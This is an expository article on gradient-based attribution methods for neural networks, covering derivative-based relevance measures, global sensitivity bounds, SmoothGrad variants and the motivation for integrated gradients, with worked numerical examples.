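# Integrated gradients and gradient-based attribution for neural networks

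## The attribution problem and the terms it needs

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a trained neural network. An analyst picks one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's score for "rooster". The method returns an attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed to that output. Every method in the family computes these numbers from derivatives of the output with respect to the input features. The older measures take the absolute value or the square of each derivative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a line from a reference input to the input under study.

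People want such a list mostly for practical reasons. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, worry about models that reach high accuracy by exploiting artefacts in their data. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation and can then allow for the model's weaknesses.

Attributions are narrower than explanations, which also include examples, rules and counterfactuals, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because doing so requires assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state them. A model of heart disease may give blood pressure a large score whether or not lowering it would help the patient.

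### The network as a function

Attribution treats a trained network as a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. The input numbers are called features. For an image, they are pixel values, three per pixel if the image is in colour. For text, they are the entries of each word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it. For a medical or financial model, they are measurements such as age or income. An analyst who doesn't need a separate score for each feature can add up the scores within a pixel or a word. Most classifiers have one output per class, so the analyst has to choose which output F stands for. The attribution for "rooster" will differ from the attribution for "hen" on the same photograph.

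F is a long chain of simple steps. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, which would need little explanation.

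The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes and every other feature is held fixed. If it equals 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives at a given input. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when its input is negative, so paths through a unit with negative input contribute nothing to the gradient. At exactly zero, the function has a corner and its derivative is undefined. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early use of gradients to explain large image classifiers, sets the derivative to 0 there.

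Backpropagation computes a gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the number of features. Nudging each feature in turn and rerunning the network would take 10,000 extra runs for an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, works through the example F(x₁, x₂) = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

The forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, and the output 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the inputs. The output is the logarithm plus the product minus the sine, so its derivatives with respect to these three values are 1, 1 and −1. The input x₁ affects the output through the logarithm, with slope 1/x₁ = 0.5, and through the product, with slope x₂ = 5, so its derivative is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes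 x₁ = 2 and the sine contributes −cos 5 = −0.284, so the derivative is 1.716. A single backward pass gives both derivatives because the derivative at each intermediate value already accounts for every step between it and the output.

According to the survey, the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as one evaluation of a function with a single output, and always less than six times as much. In the survey's test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the formula itself, and nudging the variables took nearly 29 times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a somewhat higher typical figure, four to five, and notes that the method needs extra memory because the computer must keep the forward values until the backward pass has used them. Training uses the backward pass to find derivatives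 with respect to the network's weights, while attribution leaves the weights unchanged and continues the pass through to the inputs.

### Logits and probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, its logit z, which can be any number. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

y_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k))

where k is the number of classes. The results are positive and sum to 1. Either number can serve as F, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, allows both. Sundararajan and colleagues define F with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. Sarpong and Commey define it as the logit. Simonyan and colleagues also worked with logits. When they generated images to maximise a class, they avoided the probability because it can rise merely through a fall in the other classes' scores.

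Whether we attribute the logit or the probability can change a feature's attribution. Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, with logits 3 and 1, so the probability of cat is 0.88. A feature that raises both logits by the same amount leaves that probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The derivative of the cat logit with respect to this feature is positive, but the derivative of the cat probability is zero.

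Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this fact to argue that integrated gradients must use probabilities. Two training runs could yield networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, so maps made from logits would differ between two models that classify alike. This conclusion follows if the goal is to explain the probabilities. If the goal is to explain the logit, the two networks compute different functions, so it is not a fault for their attributions to differ.

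Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradient nearly vanishes on confident predictions, which people often ask about. The derivative of y_c with respect to its own logit is y_c(1 − y_c), which is 0.25 when y_c is 0.5 and about 0.001 when y_c is 0.999. Lerma and Lucas accept that methods prone to this problem may do better with logits, but expect path-based methods such as integrated gradients to be more robust with probabilities. In the experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, methods that integrate gradients did better when explaining logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. Because the question is unsettled, a study that doesn't state its choice of output is hard to interpret.

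### What "important" can mean

People who ask which features were important may want to know how fast the output would change if a feature changed slightly, how much a feature contributed to a particular output compared with its absence, or how much the model relies on a feature over a whole dataset.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of savings to distinguish the effect of a small change in an input from the input's contribution to the output. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more capital in the second investment. But if the saver puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Ranking the investments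 by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by derivative, though both rankings are correct.

The same split appears in images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which the network classifies correctly. The flowers are not evidence of a rooster, but a map of derivatives highlights them because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would probably raise the score.

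*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, points out that derivatives and contributions also have different units. A derivative is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars therefore multiplies its derivative by a thousand and may move income to the top of a ranking, even though the model's output for every applicant and income's contribution to it stay the same.

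Permutation importance is one way to measure how much a model relies on a feature. It shuffles the feature's values across the dataset and records how far the model's accuracy falls. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) classes this as a measure of predictiveness, in contrast to methods based on the sensitivity of the output. Reliance and contribution can differ sharply. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the example of a linear model with a large coefficient on one feature. That feature matters a great deal over the dataset, but its contribution against a zero baseline is tiny for a case where its value is near zero. Ranking features by their scores on one case therefore cannot show which ones the model relies on more. A steep derivative cannot show this either. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) cautions that a network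 can respond strongly to a feature that is not critical to its overall accuracy.

A local score usually describes one input, and a global score describes a whole dataset. Averaging local scores over a dataset gives a global one. For example, *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) squares each feature's derivative so that positive and negative values don't cancel, averages over the training set, and takes the square root. The result is global, but it still measures the effect of small changes to a feature rather than the loss of accuracy. Ancona and colleagues instead use "local" for methods that measure slopes and "global" for methods that measure contributions against a baseline, though both concern a single input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their usage, so readers need to check which sense a paper uses.

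Scores may also be signed or unsigned. For images, analysts usually display an attribution as a coloured heatmap, or saliency map, often with red for features that raised the output and blue for features that lowered it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* shows why the sign matters, using a network trained to judge whether square or circular frames cover more area in an image. When the answer is squares, the circles are evidence against it, but an unsigned map would mark both as important. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute derivative out of their comparison because it hides such negative evidence. Even when the sign is kept, a feature's slope can differ in sign from its contribution. For example, a feature with a negative slope that sits below its reference value has pushed the output up. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues,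 2020) adds that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

### The baseline

A contribution can only be measured against a reference. Suppose a student asks why her essay did not get an A−. The useful reference is the essays that did, and compared with them, her thin conclusion may account for most of the gap. Compared with a blank page, the same conclusion earned her marks, so its contribution changes from negative to positive even though the essay is the same. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses a similar grading example to argue that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately, and that software should not hide it among its settings.

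The reference input is called the baseline and written x′. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. They justify the baseline by arguing that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network has no special input that means "absent", so the analyst must choose numbers to represent it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and a vector of zeros for word embeddings. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

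Contributions can depend on a baseline even when none is stated. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* considers sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, but the sine term equals 0 and the cosine term equals 1, so the paper credits x₂ with the whole prediction. This assumes that the cosine term disappears when x₂ is absent. If absent features are instead set to 0, the input equals the baseline and both contributions are zero.

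Mathematics alone does not determine the right reference. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) draws a parallel with norm theory, in which the psychologists Kahneman and Miller propose that people judge an outcome against what seems normal to them, and that people with different experience have different norms. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explained a prediction about an older man twice, once against the general population and once against other older men. Age explains little in the second comparison because the men are of similar age. Using an average as the reference can also be a problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) examines a related method from game theory that compares a prediction with the model's average output, and observes that there may be no possible case that produces that output.

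The derivative at a single input needs no baseline because it measures only how the output responds to small changes around that input. Integrated gradients accumulates derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, which helps when the output has flattened by the time the path reaches the input.

### Why evaluation is hard

An attribution map may look strange because the model uses strange features, because the attribution method misrepresents a sensible model, or because the test gives the network inputs unlike its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished these causes, so they turned to axioms.

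Researchers have since gathered several other kinds of evidence. Besides proving which methods meet which requirements, they have devised attacks that alter an input or a network so that the attribution changes but the predictions barely do. In controlled experiments, they have removed features, planted features whose role is known beforehand, or randomised a network's weights. For language models, they have compared attributions with the effect of changing the model's internal parts directly. They have also studied whether people make better judgements when shown an attribution, and scientists have reported on using the methods on their own data.

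## Absolute and squared derivatives as measures of relevance

### From choosing inputs to explaining predictions

Around 1990, researchers who trained neural networks wanted to know which inputs they could leave out. Each extra input costs money to collect, and a network with many irrelevant inputs and little training data tends to learn chance patterns in the sample. Ruck and colleagues (1990) proposed ranking the inputs by the size of the output's derivatives. Ideally they would have evaluated these derivatives at every combination of input values, but ten values for each of ten features already make ten billion combinations. Instead they took each training example and moved one feature at a time through evenly spaced values across its range, holding the other features at their actual values. In the same example, this gives 100 points per training example. They then summed the absolute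 derivatives over all these points and all the network's outputs.

The extra points help because a classifier's output may be almost flat except near the border between two classes, as Klimasauskas found by plotting the derivatives for a simple problem. If few training examples lie near the border, an average over the training examples alone may miss a feature that decides the class. But moving one feature while the others stay fixed can create combinations that never occur in the data, where there is little reason to trust the network's derivatives.

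Guo and Uhrig trained a network on thermal performance data from a nuclear power plant and averaged the absolute derivatives over only the recorded examples to find which variables most affected the plant's heat rate. They suggested that plant staff could use the ranking to decide which efforts would most improve efficiency, but they did not use it to remove inputs.

The squared version appeared in the same years. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz credit the root mean square of the derivatives to Zurada and colleagues (1994), among others, in *NeuralSens* (2020). Zurada and colleagues looked for redundant inputs to make networks smaller, by analysing how much small changes in the inputs would change the outputs. A year later, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek applied the idea to whole networks in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*. They argued that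 a network's performance on new data is related to how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input, so sensitivity could help in choosing between networks.

The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* contrasts measures that use derivatives with measures that use the size of the weights leaving each input. Tarr, for example, summed the squares of a feature's first-layer weights, reasoning that training would enlarge the weights of useful features and leave the others fluctuating around zero. This measure needs no data once the network is trained, but it ignores everything after the first layer. If a feature's only connection is a large weight into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero, the feature scores high even though the output does not respond to it and its derivative is zero.

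Baehrens and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, moved from ranking inputs over a dataset to explaining individual predictions. They used the gradient of a class probability at the given input and kept its signs, which show whether raising a feature would make the class more or less likely. Simonyan and colleagues applied the approach to large image classifiers in 2013 but dropped the signs. They scored each colour pixel by the largest absolute derivative among its three channels, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue give a score of 0.7. Linja, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Discovery from Atomic Structures using Feature Importances*, describe this kind of saliency map as an independent rediscovery of the earlier work on input sensitivity. Montavon and colleagues square the derivative instead and call the method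 sensitivity analysis, a name other writers also use for the absolute version.

### The formulas

At a single input x, the two measures of feature i are

absolute: |∂F/∂xᵢ|

squared: (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² will serve as an example here and later. At the input (2, 3), F = 18. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂² = 9, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 12. The absolute measure therefore gives 9 and 12, and the squared measure gives 81 and 144.

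Both measures rank x₂ first. At a single input they always agree on the order, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, but they can give the features different shares of the total. Here the absolute scores give 43% and 57%, while the squared scores give 36% and 64%. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* reports squared derivatives as percentages that sum to 100. Without that rescaling, the squares sum to the squared length of the gradient, here 81 + 144 = 225 = 15². That total measures how steep the function is at the input and has no fixed relation to the output of 18.

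To score a feature over a dataset of N inputs, an analyst averages:

mean absolute derivative: (1/N) Σ |∂F/∂xᵢ|

mean squared derivative: (1/N) Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

root mean squared derivative: √[(1/N) Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ)²]

where each sum runs over the N inputs and each derivative takes its value at that input. The root mean square always ranks features in the same order as the mean square, but it has the units of a derivative, which makes it easier to read. All three depend on the scale of the features. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first, and the mean square needs this most: a change of units that multiplies a derivative by a thousand multiplies the mean square by a million.

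These measures also apply to models other than neural networks. Linja and colleagues used a model that predicts the energy of an atomic structure from its distances to reference structures. They differentiated it with respect to each of its inputs, which numbered between 1,100 and 5,400 depending on the dataset, and ranked them by mean absolute derivative. The highest-ranked inputs described bonds between atoms and agreed with what chemists would expect.

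### Why the sign goes before averaging

Derivatives of opposite sign cancel in an ordinary average. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* tests its measure on data generated by

Y = cos(X₁) + sin(X₂) + 2X₃ + X₄ + X₅/100 + noise

where all five features are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative with respect to X₁ is −sin(X₁), which is negative as often as it is positive, so its average is zero. An analyst who averaged the raw derivatives would conclude that X₁ has no effect and would rank it below X₅, which barely matters. Squaring first avoids the error. For the true function, the root mean squared derivatives are about 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01. The trained network gave a matching picture: X₃ scored twice as high as X₄, the first two features scored about the same, and X₅ was negligible.

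The same thing happens with real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature and the type of day. The derivative with respect to temperature is negative in winter, when warmer weather means less heating, and positive in summer, when it means more air conditioning. Averaging the signed derivatives over the year would largely hide one of the main influences on demand.

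The order of the two steps also matters. Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, averages the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so derivatives of opposite sign can still cancel. The method nevertheless worked fairly well in Varma's tests. On smartphone data for recognising human activities, a network trained on the top-ranked 10% of features reached 93.2% accuracy, against 57.4% for the bottom-ranked 10%. On handwritten digits the figures were 88.0% and 15.3%. Cancellation evidently did not destroy the ranking on these datasets, but Varma reports no comparison with taking absolute values first, so we don't know how much the order hurt the results.

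An unsigned score loses the direction of an effect, so *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso et al.) also reports the mean and standard deviation of the signed derivatives. In a simulation with Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ + noise and a third, irrelevant feature, the derivative with respect to X₁ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. For X₂, the mean was near −0.5 and the standard deviation near 0, as expected for a constant slope.

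They read a standard deviation well above zero as evidence that the output depends non-linearly on the feature, but an interaction with another feature can also make the derivative vary. In the function x₁x₂², for example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂², which varies over a dataset although the function is linear in x₁. The standard deviation alone does not distinguish non-linearity in the feature itself from an interaction.

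### What squaring does to large values

The absolute and squared measures can rank features differently when we average them over many inputs. Suppose feature A has a derivative of 1 at all ten points of a dataset, and feature B has a derivative of 5 at one point and 0 at the other nine. The mean absolute derivative is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks first. The root mean square is 1 for A and √2.5 ≈ 1.58 for B, so B ranks first, because squaring gives more weight to the few points where a feature has a steep effect.

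Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, place both measures in one family. They raise the absolute derivatives to a power α, average them, and take the α-th root. With α = 1 this is the mean absolute derivative, and with α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. For a given feature, the value never falls as α rises, and it stays constant only if the derivative has the same size at every data point. Feature A's value would stay at 1, while feature B's would rise from 0.5 toward 5.

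Their theorem also shows what each power measures. If a feature shifts by at most a small amount ε at every data point, in whichever direction changes the output most, the absolute changes in output add up to at most ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If we instead square the changes, add them and take the root, the largest possible result is ε times the root of the sum of the squared derivatives. The maximum absolute derivative appears when ε limits the total shift across the whole dataset, because the output then changes most if the entire shift is applied at the steepest point. Choosing a power therefore means choosing which disturbances count, and the mathematics doesn't make any one choice correct.

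For this reason they recommend plotting the whole curve for each feature. Someone who must report one number should at least consider whether rare but strong effects matter. For example, a blood test that affects a model's output only for patients with one uncommon disease will rank low by mean absolute derivative, even though a doctor might consider it important.

The root mean square can be useful even without such refinements. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* applies it to networks that predict credit card default, using 30,000 payment records with 23 features. Scoring the features on 25,000 samples took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. About ten features accounted for 90% of the total score. Averaged over 30 runs, networks trained on those features alone had a test error of 18.47%, compared with 18.66% for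 networks trained on all 23. This indicates that the low-scoring features added little, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing them, because the smaller networks also had half as many hidden units and no penalty on large weights.

### Global sensitivity measures and the Sobol' bound

Engineers and applied mathematicians reached the same averages while studying how much each uncertain input of a model, such as a simulation of an epidemic, contributes to the uncertainty of the output. Their standard measure is the total Sobol' index. For feature i, it starts from the variance of the output when xᵢ varies over its range and all the other features stay fixed. The index is this variance, averaged over all settings of the other features and divided by the output's overall variance σ². It lies between 0 and 1 and includes the effects that xᵢ has in combination with other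 features. An analyst can safely fix a feature at its mean if its total index is close to zero.

Sobol' indices take many model runs to estimate, so researchers looked for cheaper substitutes. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, review two that average derivatives over the whole input space. Campolongo and colleagues (2007) used the mean absolute derivative, and Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) used the mean squared derivative,

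νᵢ = E[(∂F/∂xᵢ)²]

where E is the average over the distribution of the inputs. For independent inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that

total Sobol' index of xᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π²σ²)

The bound follows from a classical inequality, which states that the variance of a function g of one variable on [0, 1] is at most 1/π² times the average of its squared slope. When all features except xᵢ are fixed, the output is a function of xᵢ alone, so the inequality applies. Averaging both sides over the fixed features gives the numerator of the Sobol' index on the left and νᵢ/π² on the right, and dividing by σ² gives the bound. No smaller constant would work, because g(x) = cos(πx) has variance 1/2 and an average squared slope of π²/2, which makes the two sides equal.

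An example is F = x₁ + x₂/2, with both features uniform on [0, 1]. A uniform variable on [0, 1] has variance 1/12, so the two terms have variances 1/12 and 1/48, and σ² = 5/48. The features don't interact, so their total indices are their shares of the variance, 0.8 and 0.2. The derivatives are 1 and 1/2 everywhere, so ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0.25. Dividing these by π²σ² ≈ 1.028 gives upper bounds of 0.97 and 0.24, which are about a fifth above the true values but in the same order and proportion. For functions that are linear in each feature, replacing π² by 12 turns the inequality into an equality, a result Duan and Ökten attribute to Sobol'. In this example, the equality gives 0.8 and 0.2.

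For the running example x₁x₂² on the same uniform inputs, ν₁ = 1/5, ν₂ = 4/9 and σ² = 7/180. The true total indices are 0.43 and 0.76, which sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The bounds are 0.52 and 1.16. The bound for x₂ is uninformative because no index can exceed 1, but the bounds still rank the two inputs correctly.

Even the ranking of features can be wrong, because the mean squared derivative gives only an upper bound on the Sobol' index, which can be small when the derivative is large. In F = x₁ + 0.01·sin(200πx₂), for example, the sine term completes a hundred small, steep oscillations across the range of x₂. As a result, ν₂ is 19.7 while ν₁ is 1, so a ranking by derivatives puts x₂ well ahead of x₁, although x₂ accounts for less than 0.1% of the output's variance. An analyst can therefore use the bound to discard features but not to establish that a feature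 matters. The same problem can arise in a neural network whose output fluctuates between nearby inputs.

The bound's assumptions restrict its use further. Duan and Ökten give a version for independent inputs with other distributions, which replaces 1/π² with a constant that depends on the distribution. This version is looser, since for uniform inputs the constant is 1, about ten times 1/π². Both versions require independent inputs. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the parameters of their epidemic models but, as they note, it does not hold for their housing and stock-price data. It plainly does not hold for neighbouring pixels either.

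### Testing whether a feature has any effect

A trained network almost never has a derivative of exactly zero. In the *NeuralSens* simulation, the third feature had no influence on the data, but the network's root mean squared derivative for it was 0.03. We need a way to decide whether 0.03 is noise.

In the 1990s, Belue and Bauer proposed a practical way to decide which features to keep. They added a feature of random noise to the data, trained the network many times from different starting weights, and recorded the noise feature's score each time. They kept only the real features whose average score exceeded a confidence limit for the noise feature's score. The method is easy to understand but requires many training runs.

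Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, replaced the repeated training with statistical theory. Their test statistic is the average squared derivative of a network fitted to the data. The null hypothesis is that the unknown function that generated the data has a mean squared derivative of zero with respect to feature j. This can hold only if the function is flat in that feature wherever data occur. A signed average would not work, because it can be zero for a feature that matters. Pizarroso and colleagues report that White and Racine (2001) had already concluded that the average squared derivative is a valid indicator of irrelevant inputs.

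If the null hypothesis is true, any slope in the fitted network is estimation error, and the statistic is an average of squared errors. Horel and Giesecke showed that, after suitable scaling, its distribution approaches a mixture of chi-squared distributions as the dataset grows. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a chosen percentile of that distribution, such as the 95th.

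The theory covers regression with a single hidden layer, so it does not automatically extend to deep classifiers. It also concerns the relation in the data, not the behaviour of a particular trained network. Evaluating a network's derivatives is enough to find out whether it responds to a feature, without a test. As with any significance test, a large enough dataset will make a trivial effect significant. A low p-value supports the claim that a feature has some effect, but analysts rank features by the size of the statistic.

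### The average gradient outer product

The mean squared derivative treats each feature separately. To see how features act together, we can also average the products of their derivatives. The average gradient outer product is the n × n matrix

G = (1/N) Σ ∇F(x) ∇F(x)ᵀ

where ∇F(x) is the gradient written as a column. The entry in row i and column j is the average of (∂F/∂xᵢ)(∂F/∂xⱼ), so the diagonal holds the mean squared derivatives. At the single input (2, 3), the function x₁x₂² has diagonal entries 81 and 144, and both off-diagonal entries are 9 × 12 = 108.

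The off-diagonal entries help find directions along which a function changes. For F = x₁ + x₂/2, the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.25 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.5. This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 1.25, with an eigenvector proportional to (2, 1). The function changes along that direction and is constant at right angles to it, which the diagonal alone does not show. The active subspace method in engineering, as Duan and Ökten describe it, uses the leading eigenvectors to replace a model of many variables with a model of a few combinations of them. It also gives each feature an activity score, which is the sum of the leading eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the feature's component in the corresponding eigenvector. The score never exceeds the mean squared derivative, and equals it when every eigenvector is included.

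Duan and Ökten's own measure adds to each diagonal entry half the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in its row. In an Ebola model with eight parameters, this made three parameters look much more important than their activity scores did. They say this is because their measure accounts for interactions between parameters. But the off-diagonal entries are average products of slopes, which don't measure interaction. The function x₁ + x₂/2 has no interaction, yet its off-diagonal entries are 0.5, and the new measure gives its features 71% and 29% of the importance instead of 80% and 20%. The function x₁x₂ is pure interaction, yet its off-diagonal entries are zero when both features are independent and symmetric around zero.

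Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, used the matrix to help explain how networks learn. Multiplying the transpose of a layer's weight matrix by the weight matrix itself gives a product that describes which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. The paper proposes that in a trained network this product is approximately proportional to the average gradient outer product taken with respect to the layer's input, and reports a close correlation between the two in several kinds of network.

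For the first layer, this connects the two older approaches to feature selection. The diagonal of the weight product contains the sum of squared weights leaving each input, which is Tarr's measure, and the diagonal of G contains the mean squared derivatives. If the proposal is correct, the two rankings should roughly agree, and Tarr reported rankings similar to those of Ruck's derivative measure. The agreement would only be a regularity of trained networks, since one can set weights by hand so that the two measures differ completely, as in the earlier case of a hidden unit with no outgoing connection.

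Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the matrix in a learning method called the recursive feature machine. The method first fits a kernel machine, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. It then computes the model's average gradient outer product and uses it to redefine similarity, so that differences along influential directions count for more. It refits the model and repeats the cycle, so squared derivatives help train the model as well as describe it.

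### Averaging over noise around one input

The gradient at a single input can be erratic. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a small change switches a unit on or off, and saliency maps often look speckled as a result. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes m copies of the input, adds independent random noise εₖ to each, and averages the derivatives. Writing gₖ for the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ, we have

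SmoothGrad = (1/m) Σ gₖ

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/m) Σ gₖ²

VarGrad = (1/m) Σ (gₖ − ḡ)²

where ḡ is the SmoothGrad value. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives, and VarGrad is the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies. Adebayo and colleagues introduced VarGrad in 2018, and Hooker and colleagues studied all three in retraining experiments published in 2019.

A line of algebra connects them. Expanding the square in VarGrad gives the average of gₖ², minus 2ḡ times the average of gₖ, plus ḡ². Since the average of gₖ is ḡ, this simplifies to the average of gₖ² minus ḡ², so

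SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

The mean of the squared derivatives equals the square of their mean plus their variance. For example, consider x₁x₂² at (2, 3) with two noisy copies, (2, 2) and (2, 4). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4 at the first copy and 16 at the second, so SmoothGrad is 10, VarGrad is 36, and SmoothGrad-Squared is (16 + 256)/2 = 136, which equals 10² + 36. For x₂, the derivatives are 8 and 16, so SmoothGrad is 12, VarGrad is 16, and SmoothGrad-Squared is 160.

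VarGrad ranks x₁ first in this example, while the other two methods rank x₂ first, because x₁'s slope changes more under the noise and VarGrad ignores the slope's average size. In a linear model, VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large the coefficients. SmoothGrad, by contrast, can give a near-zero score to a feature whose slope varies a lot. Near the bottom of a valley, such as x² at x = 0, the noisy derivatives are negative on one side and positive on the other, so they average out to about zero. Taking the absolute value of that average does not help. The SmoothGrad-Squared score increases with both the size of the average slope and the slope's variation, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which of them produced it.

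## Integrated gradients: definition, computation and a worked example

### Saturation

A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show why the derivative at the input can miss a feature's contribution:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then saturates, staying at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the derivative at 2 is zero, so the absolute derivative, the squared derivative and gradient times input (the derivative multiplied by the feature's value) are all zero too.

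Removing features one at a time can also miss their contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough by itself, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

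Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in a large image classifier. They multiplied the pixel values of thirty photographs by a factor α, which ran from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score of the top class flattened for every photograph, at about α = 0.2 for most of them. The logits flattened too, so the softmax was not the only cause. Saturation can have a large effect on attributions. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large derivatives lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the camera score from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classifier did not need them.

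The same paper suggests that a well-trained network can have flat regions, even though zero gradients stop training, because the flatness comes late. Important features would have large gradients early in training, and these would shrink once the network has learned the features and the input lies far from the decision boundary. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues ruled out this failure with the sensitivity axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. In the one-ReLU example, the derivative at x = 2 is correctly zero, but using it as the attribution violates the axiom.

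### Finite differences and implementation invariance

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method gets past flat regions by taking a large step at each unit of the network instead of an infinitely small one. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input and records how much each unit's value changes. For a nonlinear unit, it then divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. Ancona and colleagues showed that a basic version of DeepLIFT is ordinary backpropagation with this ratio in place of the derivative at each nonlinear unit.

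In the one-ReLU example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, although the derivative at −1 is zero. Multiplying the change in x by this ratio and the two factors of −1 gives 2 × (−1) × (1/2) × (−1) = 1, the full change in output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also works backwards through the layers. It starts with the output score and divides each unit's share of that score among the unit's inputs, typically in proportion to their weighted values.

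Both methods can satisfy the sensitivity axiom, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that they break a second one, implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. Training can end at different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which weights training reached. Derivatives meet this requirement because they depend only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same derivative however we divide the calculation into steps.

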